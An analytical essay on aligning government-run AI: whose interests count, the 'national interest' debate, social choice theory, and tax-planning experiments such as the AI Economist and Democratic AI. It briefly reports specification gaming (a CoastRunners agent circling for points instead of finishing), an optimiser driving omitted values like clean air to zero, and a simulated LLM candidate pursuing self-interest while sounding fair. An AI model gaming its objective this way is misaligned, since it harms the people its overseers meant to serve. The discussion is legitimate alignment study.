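# Aligning an AI that acts for a nation: whose interests count and how its goals are set

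## What "acting for a nation" means, and why the goal is hard to state

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) observes that most technical discussion in the field centers on one person and one machine. This doesn't fit governments well, because a government may use an AI system to set taxes, pay benefits, advise diplomats or plan a military operation, and the system acts in the name of millions of people who want different things. A system's *principal* is the person or body it acts for, and its *objective* is what developers build or tell it to pursue. Anyone judging a government's AI needs to know whose interests it counts, who wrote its objective, what the objective leaves out and who can correct it.

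A hypothetical trade agreement would raise national income by 10 billion a year through cheaper imports and larger exports, but it would close the country's textile industry, which employs 40,000 people, nearly all of them in two towns. The trade ministry asks an AI system whether to sign. The system will recommend signing if the ministry has told it to maximise total income, but will probably recommend refusing if the ministry has told it to protect work in poor regions. Governments routinely promise to do both. A more capable system would forecast the effects of signing more accurately, but that would not settle which instruction the ministry should give.

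### Four possible principals

The phrase "on behalf of the country" can refer to at least four principals, and they part company over the textile mills.

One candidate is the state as a lasting body, which signs treaties, carries debts and outlives every cabinet. It might keep the mills open because a country at war needs uniforms, or sign because abandoning a finished negotiation would make other states trust it less for decades. Another is the government of the day. Ministers have the legal power to instruct the system, but they also want to carry out their programme and win the next election. If the two towns are in closely fought constituencies, ministers will care more about those 40,000 jobs than about the same jobs elsewhere. The third candidate is the present citizens, who have the strongest claim under democratic theory. But they gain as shoppers, lose as weavers and have no single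 view of the deal.

The broadest option is to count everyone the decision affects. That includes residents without citizenship, who may run half the looms but cannot vote, and people not yet born, who will inherit the treaty and the towns. It also includes workers abroad, though what a nation owes to foreigners is a separate dispute. A system that follows the wishes of living citizens will protect future people only as far as living citizens care about them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, expects that concern to weaken for more distant future people, and prefers to count them on the view that they matter in their own right.

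LaCroix (2026), *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, builds a general account of alignment around this difficulty, in which a system is aligned only relative to some principal, and only to some degree. LaCroix separates "shareholders", who build, run, regulate, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects, and he expects the most serious failures where the two groups do not overlap. In the trade case, the ministry and its software supplier are shareholders, while a weaver without citizenship is only a stakeholder, so a system can serve the ministry perfectly and still fail her. The argument is conceptual, and LaCroix offers no measurements for it. If it is right, a government's AI can't be called "aligned" without naming someone it is aligned with. He also argues that as a designer adds principals, the goals they all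 share become fewer and vaguer, which makes the objective harder to write.

### The dispute over "national interest"

Scholars of foreign policy have argued for about ninety years over whether "the national interest" refers to anything. Politicians use the phrase readily, and it seems to identify both the right principal and the right goal.

The American historian Charles Beard published *The Idea of National Interest* in 1934. According to *Hans Morgenthau and the National Interest* (2016), Beard argued that sectional interests had come to dominate American foreign policy, and he asked whether a national interest existed at all. In a lecture that The Harvard Crimson (1934) reported, he complained that national interests often contradict one another and that the government never draws up a balance sheet, as a merchant would, to weigh gains against losses. In the same lecture, Beard decided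 whom to leave out before weighing any gains or losses, which is a warning he probably did not intend. He defined a nation as a collection of people capable of governing themselves and working together, then said that the national interest forbade bringing in "races that cannot fit".

His suspicion also applies to the trade agreement. The mill owners will call textiles a national interest and the exporters will say the same of the treaty, but each group will be describing its own income.

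Hans Morgenthau took the other side. He was the best-known American advocate of "realism", the school that explains world politics through power and interest. He introduced his concept of the national interest in a 1949 essay to correct what he saw as legalism, moralism and sentimentalism in American politics. In *The Reality of the National Interest*, the fullest short defence of the concept, Morgenthau (1980) argued that a rational approach to foreign policy has to assume that the national interest exists as "an objective datum". Otherwise there would be only opinions, and the most powerful opinion would win. He cited British policy as evidence. For four centuries, through every change of ruling class and ideology, Britain worked to preserve a balance of power in Europe because its security depended on that balance whoever was in office. He agreed that special interests hide behind the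 phrase "national interest", but argued that misuse does not invalidate an idea and only obliges the analyst to separate the misuse from the fact.

That reply is fair, but the rest of the argument is weaker. If foreign policy would be mere opinion without an objective national interest, that is a reason to hope such an interest exists, but it doesn't prove that one does. The British case is good evidence that a country can have a stable strategic need, at least if it is an island facing a continent of rivals. But it doesn't help a trade ministry decide whether cheaper shirts for everybody justify ruining two towns.

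The political scientist Arnold Wolfers made the classic objection to appeals to the "national interest" in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952). He allowed that the term has some content, since a policy in the national interest puts the nation's demands ahead of those of individuals, of groups within the nation and of mankind as a whole. Beyond that, he thought, "it has very little meaning", and it lets people attach an attractive name to whatever policy they already favour. He also noticed that its meaning had changed within twenty years. In Beard's day, people who appealed to the national interest wanted policy to serve the general welfare rather than pressure groups. By 1952 they feared that policy was serving the whole world at the nation's expense, and they meant military security. When Americans debated the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping canal and plainly an economic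 project, its defenders talked mainly about its value in wartime, and some opponents talked mainly about how easily an enemy could attack it.

Wolfers went on to show that "national security", though it sounds more exact, also leaves much open. A nation has to decide what to protect, which may be only its independence and territory or may include its citizens' investments abroad. It has to decide how much security it wants, because each increase requires higher taxes, lower welfare benefits or more years of military service, and at some point the gain is no longer worth it. It also has to choose the means. After the First World War the French government wanted to keep Germany militarily powerless, while President Wilson believed that fair treatment would remove Germany's reasons to attack again, and both called their policy security. Seeking too much security can even be self-defeating, because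 neighbours may read a defensive build-up as preparation for attack and arm in reply. Wolfers called this spiral the "security dilemma", a term he took from John Herz. He accepted that nations may defend themselves, but asked anyone recommending security to state how much and by what means.

The vagueness of the phrase can help people who disagree about foreign policy form a coalition, but it is much less useful in an instruction to a machine. Somebody has to fill in the blanks that Wolfers listed before an AI system can act on "protect national security". If ministers don't, the developer will do it in the training data or the system will do it in its own reasoning, where a parliament is unlikely to see it.

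### What an AI system can be aligned with

Even if the ministry settles on a principal, it still has to say what about that principal the system should follow. Iason Gabriel, then a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six answers. He defined them mainly for one person with one machine, and the right-hand column below extends them to the trade case.

| Target | What the system does for one person | What it might do for the trade ministry |
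|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Reads "raise national income" literally and recommends signing |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Infers that ministers also want to spare the towns, and proposes a slow phase-in |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Studies past treaties, or what shoppers buy, and continues the pattern |
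| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Estimates how citizens would choose if they understood the forecasts |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Weighs health, safety, work and schooling across the population |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Applies a principle such as "no region bears a loss without compensation" |

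An AI that follows its instructions literally can defeat their purpose. In Gabriel's example, an AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An objective for a whole country is bound to be incomplete too, and "national income" omits most of what the two towns stand to lose. Following what the principal means is better, but people can mean something foolish or cruel, and a fast system will meet situations nobody had any intentions about. Gabriel considers a single user, but in a cabinet, ministers can agree on a sentence precisely because each of them means something different by it.

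A system could infer what people want from their behaviour, which it can observe, but many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and ordinary behaviour reveals little about what people would want in an emergency. People also choose things that harm them, and they have preferences about how others should live. Gabriel's strongest objection here, which he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people adapt to deprivation. If the mill towns have had thirty bad years, their inhabitants may have stopped asking for much, and a system that learned from their behaviour would infer that a small payment was enough. Another option is to ask what people would want if they were rational and informed. This removes some errors, but it replaces observation with someone's model of an ideal citizen, and a well-informed person can still wish others harm.

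Objective well-being has the advantage that people disagree about it less than one might expect; most accept that it includes health, security, shelter, education and social ties. But it is an inadequate goal when helping one person means harming another. A society might well benefit from punishing an innocent man to prevent a riot, but doing so would still be wrong. Gabriel therefore settles on values, meaning principles that can include rights, fairness and the claims of future people, and that can require some obedience while setting limits on it.

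Gabriel must then ask which principles to use and who may choose them. He looks for a fair way to choose rather than for the true moral theory, because reasonable people would go on disagreeing with that theory, and building it into powerful machines would amount to imposing it on them. He partly accepts that a government could use its own society's shared principles of justice, but he has three worries. A practice can be popular and still oppressive. Societies with decent but different moralities have often fought each other. And AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide along national borders.

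### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides the problem differently, according to whose goals are at stake. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Most of the difference between the two consists of *externalities*, the economists' term for uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them.

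In one pair of their examples, an engineer builds a recommendation system to keep users on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If he is dismayed, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. The software and the harm are the same in both cases. The distinction also applies to the ministry. If ministers wanted growth and never foresaw what would happen to the towns, they specified their goal badly, and a better specification would help. If they foresaw it and accepted it because the towns vote for the opposition, the system already serves its operator, and the remedy is courts, elections and a free press rather than a better specification.

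The two kinds of alignment remain distinct when the operator is a government, even though a government is meant to act on behalf of society. Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark in which they merge, called "ideal social alignment", where society has a complete ranking of all the relevant options and itself creates, operates and controls the system. A real government meets neither condition and is at best a representative of society. Their warning about an altruistic operator fits it closely. Someone who sincerely pursues what he takes to be society's preferences, they argue, becomes a dictator as soon as he has them wrong or they change, unless some democratic process can correct him.

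A socially aligned system can still hurt some people. Korinek and Balwit say that a system that creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may be well worth having, provided society would choose that balance. They use "society" for groups of different sizes, from a club or company to a country or the world. Larger groups generally agree on less. A system can also be well aligned with one group but harm the larger one around it, as when a country's military AI serves its own citizens but frightens neighbouring countries.

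### When majorities go round in a circle

All of this assumes that society has preferences and would choose some balance. The obvious way to find out is to let people vote, which works fairly well for a choice between two policies. With three, majority votes can fail to produce a consistent ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785.

Give the trade ministry three policies. Under A it signs the agreement and does nothing more. Under B it signs and taxes the gains to compensate the mill towns. Under C it refuses. Divide the citizens into three groups of equal size:

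| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting regions | A | B | C |
| Mill towns | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

Each group's ranking makes sense. The exporters want the treaty, preferably without the tax. The mill towns want compensation or, failing that, to keep their mills. The remaining third mildly dislike the treaty and dislike the tax more. But the majority preferences form a cycle. The exporters and the remaining third prefer A to B, the exporters and the mill towns prefer B to C, and the mill towns and the remaining third prefer C to A. Whichever policy the ministry adopts, two thirds of the country would prefer the same alternative.

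A system told to "do what the majority prefers" has no stable answer here. If it compares policies one pair at a time, the order decides the result. If it compares A and B first, A wins but then loses to C. If it compares B and C first, B wins but then loses to A. If it compares C and A first, C wins but then loses to B. The last policy to enter always wins, so the engineer who sets the order also chooses the nation's trade policy, perhaps without realizing it.

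Korinek and Balwit write that voters "frequently" arrive at such cycles, which seems too strong for the simplest case. If three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or one in eighteen. The risk rises with more voters and options, but real opinions are not random, and on many questions people's preferences follow patterns that prevent cycles.

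The economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. He considered every rule that takes each person's ranking of at least three options and produces one collective ranking, complete and without cycles, for a society of two or more people. He then set four conditions, which in plain words are these:

- *Any opinions allowed.* The rule has to work whatever rankings people hold.
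- *Unanimity.* If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence.* How the collective ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on where they place some third option.
- *No dictator.* There is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. A designer therefore has to give up at least one, and which one is open to argument. Collective choice is still possible, though people sometimes cite the theorem as if it weren't. One option is to limit the range of opinions the rule must handle. If the ministry were only setting a tariff rate, and each citizen had a favourite rate and liked other rates less the further they were from it, majority voting would produce no cycle. Another option is to give up independence, as points systems do,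 but then adding a third policy with no chance of winning can reverse the order of the other two.

Korinek and Balwit give up completeness. Their system follows a *partial ordering*, meaning that it acts on comparisons society broadly agrees about, such as that saving lives is good, and takes no guidance from the rest. They see rights as a common example, since a right firmly settles a few questions and leaves the others to politics. This is an attractive constraint on a government's AI, and probably the most defensible of the ways out for decisions that people care about deeply. The ministry cannot use it to decide whether to sign the treaty, because the country has no settled view on that question.

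### Adding up welfare

Another way around Arrow's result is to use more information than the rankings his rules take as input. A ranking shows that the mill towns put A last, but it doesn't show whether A would annoy them or destroy them. If the ministry knew how much each person stood to gain or lose, it could draw up the balance sheet Beard asked for.

John Harsanyi, another economist, gave the standard argument for doing so in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences among risky prospects obey the usual rules of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose that society's preferences obey them too, and that whenever every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent as well. Then, Harsanyi proved, social welfare must take the form of a weighted sum:

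W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + ... + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, a number for how well an outcome suits them, and w₁ is the weight that society gives that person. The other terms are defined in the same way, up to person n. A formula like this, which scores outcomes for a whole society by how its members fare, is called a *social welfare function*. It appeals to AI developers because many AI systems learn by maximising a number.

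Votes supply neither the weights nor the common unit in which to measure the utilities. Go back to the three groups and invent some utilities that agree with their rankings:

| Group | A: sign | B: sign and compensate | C: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting regions | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Mill towns | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Sum with equal weights** | **12** | **14** | **8** |

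With equal weights, the ministry should sign and compensate. If the third group feels everything ten times as strongly as the table assumes, its row becomes 20, 10 and 30, the sums become 30, 23 and 35, and the ministry should refuse. If instead the original table stands and the exporting regions get a weight of three, perhaps on the grounds that future growth depends on them, the sums become 32, 28 and 8, and the ministry should sign without compensation. Any of the three policies can win even though each citizen's ranking, and therefore each ballot, stays the same.

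The calculation also shows that weights and units are hard to tell apart. Multiplying a group's utilities by ten because its members feel more has the same effect on W as multiplying its weight by ten because they matter more. We therefore can't tell from W whether a designer was making a claim about people's minds or about justice. Someone's choices among gambles can show that they prefer B to C twice as strongly as C to A, but not how strong their preferences are compared with a neighbour's. Harsanyi's proof does not remove this problem of *comparability between persons*. Sen also objected that the utilities in the theorem describe choices among gambles, and that it takes a separate argument to show that they measure how well a person's life is going.

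In practice designers fill this gap, usually with money. Korinek and Balwit point out that if every person's utility rises in strict proportion to their consumption, and all weights are equal, the sum reduces to total consumption, regardless of who consumes. The ministry's original instruction to maximise income is close to this, and it makes the strong assumption that an extra hundred a year does as much for a shipping magnate as for a laid-off weaver. If the designer assumes instead that extra money adds less the more a person has, the result shifts towards the towns, by an amount that depends on how quickly the benefit is assumed to fall. A third option is the rule economists name after the philosopher John Rawls, which judges each policy by how the worst-off person fares under it. In the original table this favours B, where the lowest figure is 1, against 0 under the other two policies.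 The rule needs no weights, but the ministry still has to compare people to know who is worst off.

A legislature could set the weights openly, as it roughly does when it passes a tax schedule, and citizens could then vote out the legislators who set them. But a weaver without citizenship cannot vote, and neither can a child who will grow up in one of the towns twenty years from now. The ministry therefore has no ranking to start from for either of them, so someone else has to supply their utilities as well as their weights.

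## A formula for national welfare: the AI Economist

In 2020 a team at Salesforce Research, the research arm of an American software company, wrote down utilities and weights for a tiny simulated society. Their AI Economist is a program that sets taxes for its workers and learns by trial and error which taxes score best on a welfare formula. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described the first version in *The AI Economist* (2020) and a revised one in *The AI Economist* (2021). Researchers have since moved on to planners built from language models, but both papers are still worth studying in detail because the machine's objective is a social welfare function that anyone can read.

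### The simulated economy

The workers live on a grid with patches of wood and stone and stretches of water they can't cross. The main version has four workers, and a run lasts 1,000 time steps. At each step a worker can move, gather material, offer to buy or sell some, or build a house from one unit of wood and one of stone. A house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Every action takes effort; in the 2021 version, building takes ten times as much as moving one square.

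A worker's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's coins, L is the effort spent so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. At the 2021 setting of η = 0.23, the hundredth coin adds about a quarter as much as the first. All the workers have this same function, so the researchers settled the problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's by assumption.

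At the start of each of the ten tax periods in a run, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, the simulation collects the tax and shares the revenue equally, so anyone who paid less than the average gets back more than they paid. The planner can observe coins, materials and market prices but not skill or effort, much as a tax office can see what people earn but not how hard they worked for it.

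The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning. A worker's reward at each step is the change in its own utility, and the planner's reward is the change in the welfare score. Training them together is unstable because each new tax schedule changes which actions benefit a worker most, and each change in the workers' behaviour changes which schedule is best. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then capped tax rates at 10% and gradually raised the cap to 100%.

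The simulated workers specialized into occupations that nobody had programmed. Low-skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled worker bought materials to build with. High earners also learned to avoid tax by alternating between periods of high and low earnings, which moved more of their income into brackets with low rates.

### Two formulas

The planner's main objective in 2020 was

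welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of people and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. G is the sum of the income gaps between each pair of people, divided by N times total income. Equality is 1 if everybody has the same amount and 0 if one person has everything.

The 2021 planner trained on this objective and, separately, on a second:

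welfare = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + ... + ωₙuₙ, with each ω proportional to 1/C

This formula is Harsanyi's weighted sum with specific weights. A worker with 10 coins gets nine times the weight of a worker with 90.

Take a country of three citizens and two possible policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 10, 20, 90 | 25, 30, 45 |
| Total income | 120 | 100 |
| Sum of the gaps between pairs | 160 | 40 |
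| Gini index | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Equality | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| **Equality × productivity** | **40** | **80** |

A planner told to maximise total income will choose A, and a planner told to maximise equality times productivity will choose B. B also scores higher on weighted utility, by about 17 to 10 before deducting effort.

Multiplied out for three people, the first formula equals twice the lowest income plus the middle income, and the highest income drops out. Policy A scores 2 × 10 + 20 = 40, and it would still score 40 if the richest citizen earned 900 instead of 90. In larger groups, the weights fall in even steps from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest, whose earnings affect the score only through the tax they yield and the trade they bring to others. Some people would defend that weighting, but I doubt many legislators would guess it from the words "equality times productivity".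 The formula also ignores effort, so a society that works itself to exhaustion scores the same as one that earns the same coins with little effort.

### How the planner compared with other tax systems

The researchers tested the planner against three alternatives. One was a free market with no tax. Another was the US federal schedule for single filers in 2018, with rates from 10% to 37%. The strongest was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate at each level of income:

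rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here g is the weight society puts on people above that income, and a compares how many people earn about that much with how many earn more. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people's earnings respond when they can keep more of each extra coin. If g is 0.2 and a is 1.5, raising e from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best rate from 52% to 35%.

Zheng and colleagues found in 2020 that the AI planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with the free market, a gain of about 31% in the product of the two. It scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on the same measure. Its unusual tax schedule had a higher top rate than either alternative but low rates on incomes just below the top.

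That 16% somewhat overstates the planner's advantage, because the researchers had not set up the Saez formula to maximise equality times productivity. In 2021 they tuned its elasticity separately for each objective. With four workers, the planner still beat the formula by 12% on equality times productivity and 8% on weighted utility, but with ten workers its lead shrank to 8.6% and 2%. In a much simpler economy that meets Saez's assumptions, the planner and the formula gave nearly the same answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the larger simulation to trade. Saez assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect other people's incomes, but in that simulation the top builder buys less wood and stone when taxed at a higher rate, so the gatherers earn less.

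The ranking of the two baseline tax schedules also depended on the welfare formula. The Saez schedule always beat the US federal one on weighted utility, but the federal schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

The 2020 team also tested a tax schedule from the simulation on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute rounds for real money. The AI schedule roughly matched Saez's on equality times productivity and beat all three alternatives on utility weighted by inverse income. The evidence is encouraging but thin. The game had no trading, and the researchers shrank the income brackets to a third of their size and dropped 14 of 125 rounds because output was very low. Participants also blocked each other from reaching resources, which the simulated workers had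 not learned to do. The researchers did not endorse the schedule for a real economy.

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) later cast doubt on how much the planner's sophistication mattered. In *Large Legislative Models*, they blanked out everything the planner could observe and its performance did not change, which implies that fixed rates would have worked just as well. In two of three other test environments, the planner was matched or beaten by a far simpler algorithm that mostly repeats its best option so far and occasionally tries another. These results do not affect the finding about the formulas, which would constrain a simple optimiser just as much.

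### When the formula omits something

Both objectives leave out nearly everything a government is responsible for, including health, safety and the environment. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when such an omission does harm.

In their model, a principal cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The principal gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving its score for as long as it can. Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score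 higher, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose the omitted attribute is clean air, and a country values income and clean air equally, so its welfare is their sum. Its resources limit it to combinations where income² + air² is at most 100. The planner's score is income alone.

| Stage | Income (the planner's score) | Clean air | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6 | 8 | 14 |
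| Middle | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The score rises at every stage. At first welfare rises too, because the country began with plenty of clean air and little income, and citizens would have good reason to praise the planner. By the end they are worse off than if they had never switched it on. I find this the most worrying feature of the model, because a trial that ended early would have shown no problem.

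Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. Their second theorem identifies when the loss of welfare has no limit. The condition is roughly that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while welfare stays above a given level. For example, no amount of income can make up for air that keeps getting worse. If the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete objective brings welfare to or below any given level, however low, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, the principal may be able to use some incomplete objectives without disaster.

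They offer two remedies. The objective can refer to the whole state of the world, so that it penalises large changes even to things nobody thought to list. Alternatively, the principal can regularly revise the objective to reflect the current state of resources, which in their model produces value even when the machine behaves as badly as its instructions allow. In the table, a ministry that reviewed the planner at the middle stage could add clean air to the score before losing anything. This would require someone to measure air quality and the ministry to accept slower growth in a figure it has publicly promoted.

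The theorems assume a machine that can shift any resource and never stops early. The AI Economist is much more limited. Its objective, equality times productivity, omits workers' effort, but the planner controls only tax rates. Workers still decide how hard to work, which protects them from being pushed to work too hard. A national system that could also set working hours, or cut off benefits to people who refused a job, would remove that protection.

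### The weight of future citizens

A planner that acts over time also needs a rule for comparing welfare now with welfare later. Reinforcement learning usually uses a *discount factor*, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Zheng and colleagues used 0.998. Over 1,000 steps, that compounds to about 0.135, so a gain at the end of a run counts for less than a seventh of the same gain at the start. They list the value among the training settings, alongside the learning rates.

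In the simulation the same few workers live through the whole run, so discounting only shifts weight between earlier and later parts of their lives. In a national planner with a long horizon, it would shift weight between people. At a yearly discount rate r, the welfare of someone living t years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + r)^t:

| Yearly rate | In 25 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
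| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

Suppose building a sea wall lowers the welfare of today's citizens by one unit and prevents a loss of 20 units for people a century from now. At an annual discount rate of 1%, the future benefit is worth 7.4 units today, so the planner builds the wall. At 3%, the benefit is worth 1.04 units, which is barely enough for the planner to build it. At 5%, it is worth 0.15 units, so the planner doesn't build the wall and the coast floods.

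It can be reasonable to discount future money, since money can earn interest and later generations may be richer. Discounting welfare itself is harder to defend, because it makes people count for less merely for being born later. Even a zero discount rate leaves out later welfare if the planner's horizon is short. The AI Economist gives no weight to anything that happens after step 1,000, whatever the discount factor.

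### Language models as tax planners

By 2025 researchers were replacing these specially trained networks with language models, which can play a worker with a biography or a planner who explains a tax plan in words. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers in its main experiments. Each worker had skills drawn from US census data and a persona, such as a teacher who regards tax as a civic duty or the founder of a small company who resents it. In one version, workers lose utility if they are dissatisfied with the tax system, so their political opinions directly affect the welfare score. The planner, also a language model, sees past results and proposes new tax rates. It again aims to maximize utility weighted by inverse income, this time without discounting.

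With those opinionated workers, the planner's schedule raised welfare 93% above its level under US federal rates. A Saez schedule, which the researchers tuned by searching around the planner's solution, raised it 114%. The Saez schedule also produced higher welfare with purely rational workers. These comparisons don't support the abstract's claim of an improvement over Saez. They do show that an off-the-shelf language model with no training for the task came fairly close to a specialist formula.

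Karten and colleagues then let the workers vote. Each tax year, candidates published their reasoning and a tax plan, and a majority chose the next planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and held their own utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's stayed about 25% lower. Among 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good plan won and drifted when a poor one did. One sample candidate openly looked for a plan that would protect its own company's margins "while sounding fair to the median voter". The researchers report only one run of each kind, so the numbers are weak evidence. But the run with three workers illustrates a problem with relying on elections to fix a badly chosen formula. The excluded worker had a vote in every election and lost every time, a result Karten and colleagues describe as a "tyranny of the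 masses".

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) went further and left the formula out of the planner's instructions. It simulated 50 households over 120 months, with a language model as the government. The prompt showed the model past figures for equality and productivity but didn't tell it to maximise their product. Instead, it told the model to build the society "that you consider best for society" and gave it total freedom over tax rates. The researchers measured results by equality times productivity, and the model overtook the US federal and Saez tax systems after about 40 months and mostly stayed ahead.

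Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it avoids contentious calculations of welfare. I think it only moves those calculations into the model, which still has to trade equality against output. The model does so according to whatever it learned in training, and it is instructed not to show its reasoning. Prices also rose by about 8% a year under *TaxAgent*, faster than under the Saez system, and the score did not include inflation.

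The simulations also disagree about how productive a free market is. In the AI Economist, the free market always produces the most and taxes reduce output, while in *TaxAgent* the free market does worst on both productivity and equality. A government that adopted either planner would be adopting its builders' economic assumptions as well as their values.

### Who should choose the formula

The obvious complaint about the AI Economist is that a few researchers at a software company decided what counts as a good society. They picked equality times productivity as the goal, gave everyone the same utility function and set the discount factor. Zheng and colleagues saw part of the danger, warning in 2020 that someone could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind the results of an AI system. They asked two outside reviewers whether the work was safe to publish,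 but they chose the formula themselves.

They reply that a written objective is open to challenge, and in the 2021 paper they hope that open-source code will let a broad audience "inspect, debate, and build" policymaking frameworks. This is a strong reply. Anyone can work out by hand that equality times productivity gives the richest person a weight of zero, and a legislature that dislikes this can change the weights and run the simulation again. Nobody can do the same with a language model told to pursue whatever society it considers best. Human governments rarely state their weights, so the formula is also easier to challenge than a cabinet's priorities.

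Still, a citizen would need more than the formula. Zheng and colleagues concede that they can't intuitively explain the tax schedules their planner produced, so a taxpayer could learn what the system was maximising without learning why her own rate went up. Some of the value judgments are also made outside the formula, in settings such as the discount factor that look purely technical. And an objection accomplishes little unless somebody with authority over the system has to answer it. In these experiments the researchers had that authority, and the workers whose taxes they set could not object. If a finance ministry used such a planner, parliament could vote on the discount factor as well as the weights, and vote on both again after seeing the results.

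## A goal learned from votes: the Democratic AI experiments

A ministry that could not agree on a welfare formula might let citizens vote on policies and train its AI system to win those votes. Researchers at DeepMind and three British universities tried this on a small scale. They had a system design a rule for sharing money among the players of an online game and rewarded it only for the votes its rule received. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* that the method spares AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective.

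### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds of a game. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same amount (2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the version of the game). Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" then shares it out according to some rule.

Suppose Anna receives 10 coins and Ben, Carla and Dan receive 4 each. They contribute 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the fund of 13 coins grows by a factor of 1.6 to 20.8. The researchers compared the AI's rule for dividing the fund with three standard ones. The *strict egalitarian* rule gives everyone the same amount. The *libertarian* rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, on the principle that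 people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting wealth.

| Player | Coins received | Coins contributed | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 5 (50%) | 5.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 (100%) | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 (75%) | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Dan | 4 | 1 (25%) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Equal payouts favour Dan, who ends the round with 8.2 coins because he kept 3, while Ben, who gave everything, ends with 5.2. In a first experiment with 756 people, the richest player's contributions fell over the ten rounds under this rule and rose under the libertarian rule, which left the players very unequal.

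The liberal egalitarian rule has a different weakness, because contributing can leave a player worse off. Anna put in 5 coins and got 4.2 back. Given what the others contributed, she would have done best to keep all 10. Poorer players in the experiment soon learned to contribute more under this rule, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat, which kept the fund smaller than it could have been.

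### From human play to simulated voters

Training a system on live games would have cost too much, so the researchers built a simulation. They used about 4,000 records of people playing pilot versions to train neural networks to predict how much a person would contribute next, given the play so far. These networks served as the simulated players.

The researchers also needed simulated voters. In the pilots, the best predictor of someone's vote was their payout relative to the coins they had been given. A simulated voter therefore chose rule A over rule B with probability

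1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is the player's total payout under A minus their total payout under B, divided by the coins they receive each round. If Anna earns 10 coins more under A over the whole game, d is 1 and she votes for A with a probability of about 80%. A player who receives 2 coins a round reaches the same probability with only 2 extra coins. A coin therefore moves that player's vote five times as much as it moves Anna's, which gave the system a reason to favour the poor quite apart from their numbers.

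The researchers then trained the system by reinforcement learning. The system divided the fund in one set of simulated games, and the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among a family of sharing rules, divided it in another. The reward was the expected number of votes for the system from players who had experienced both. The researchers tested the result on new people, used their play to improve the simulation, and repeated the process.

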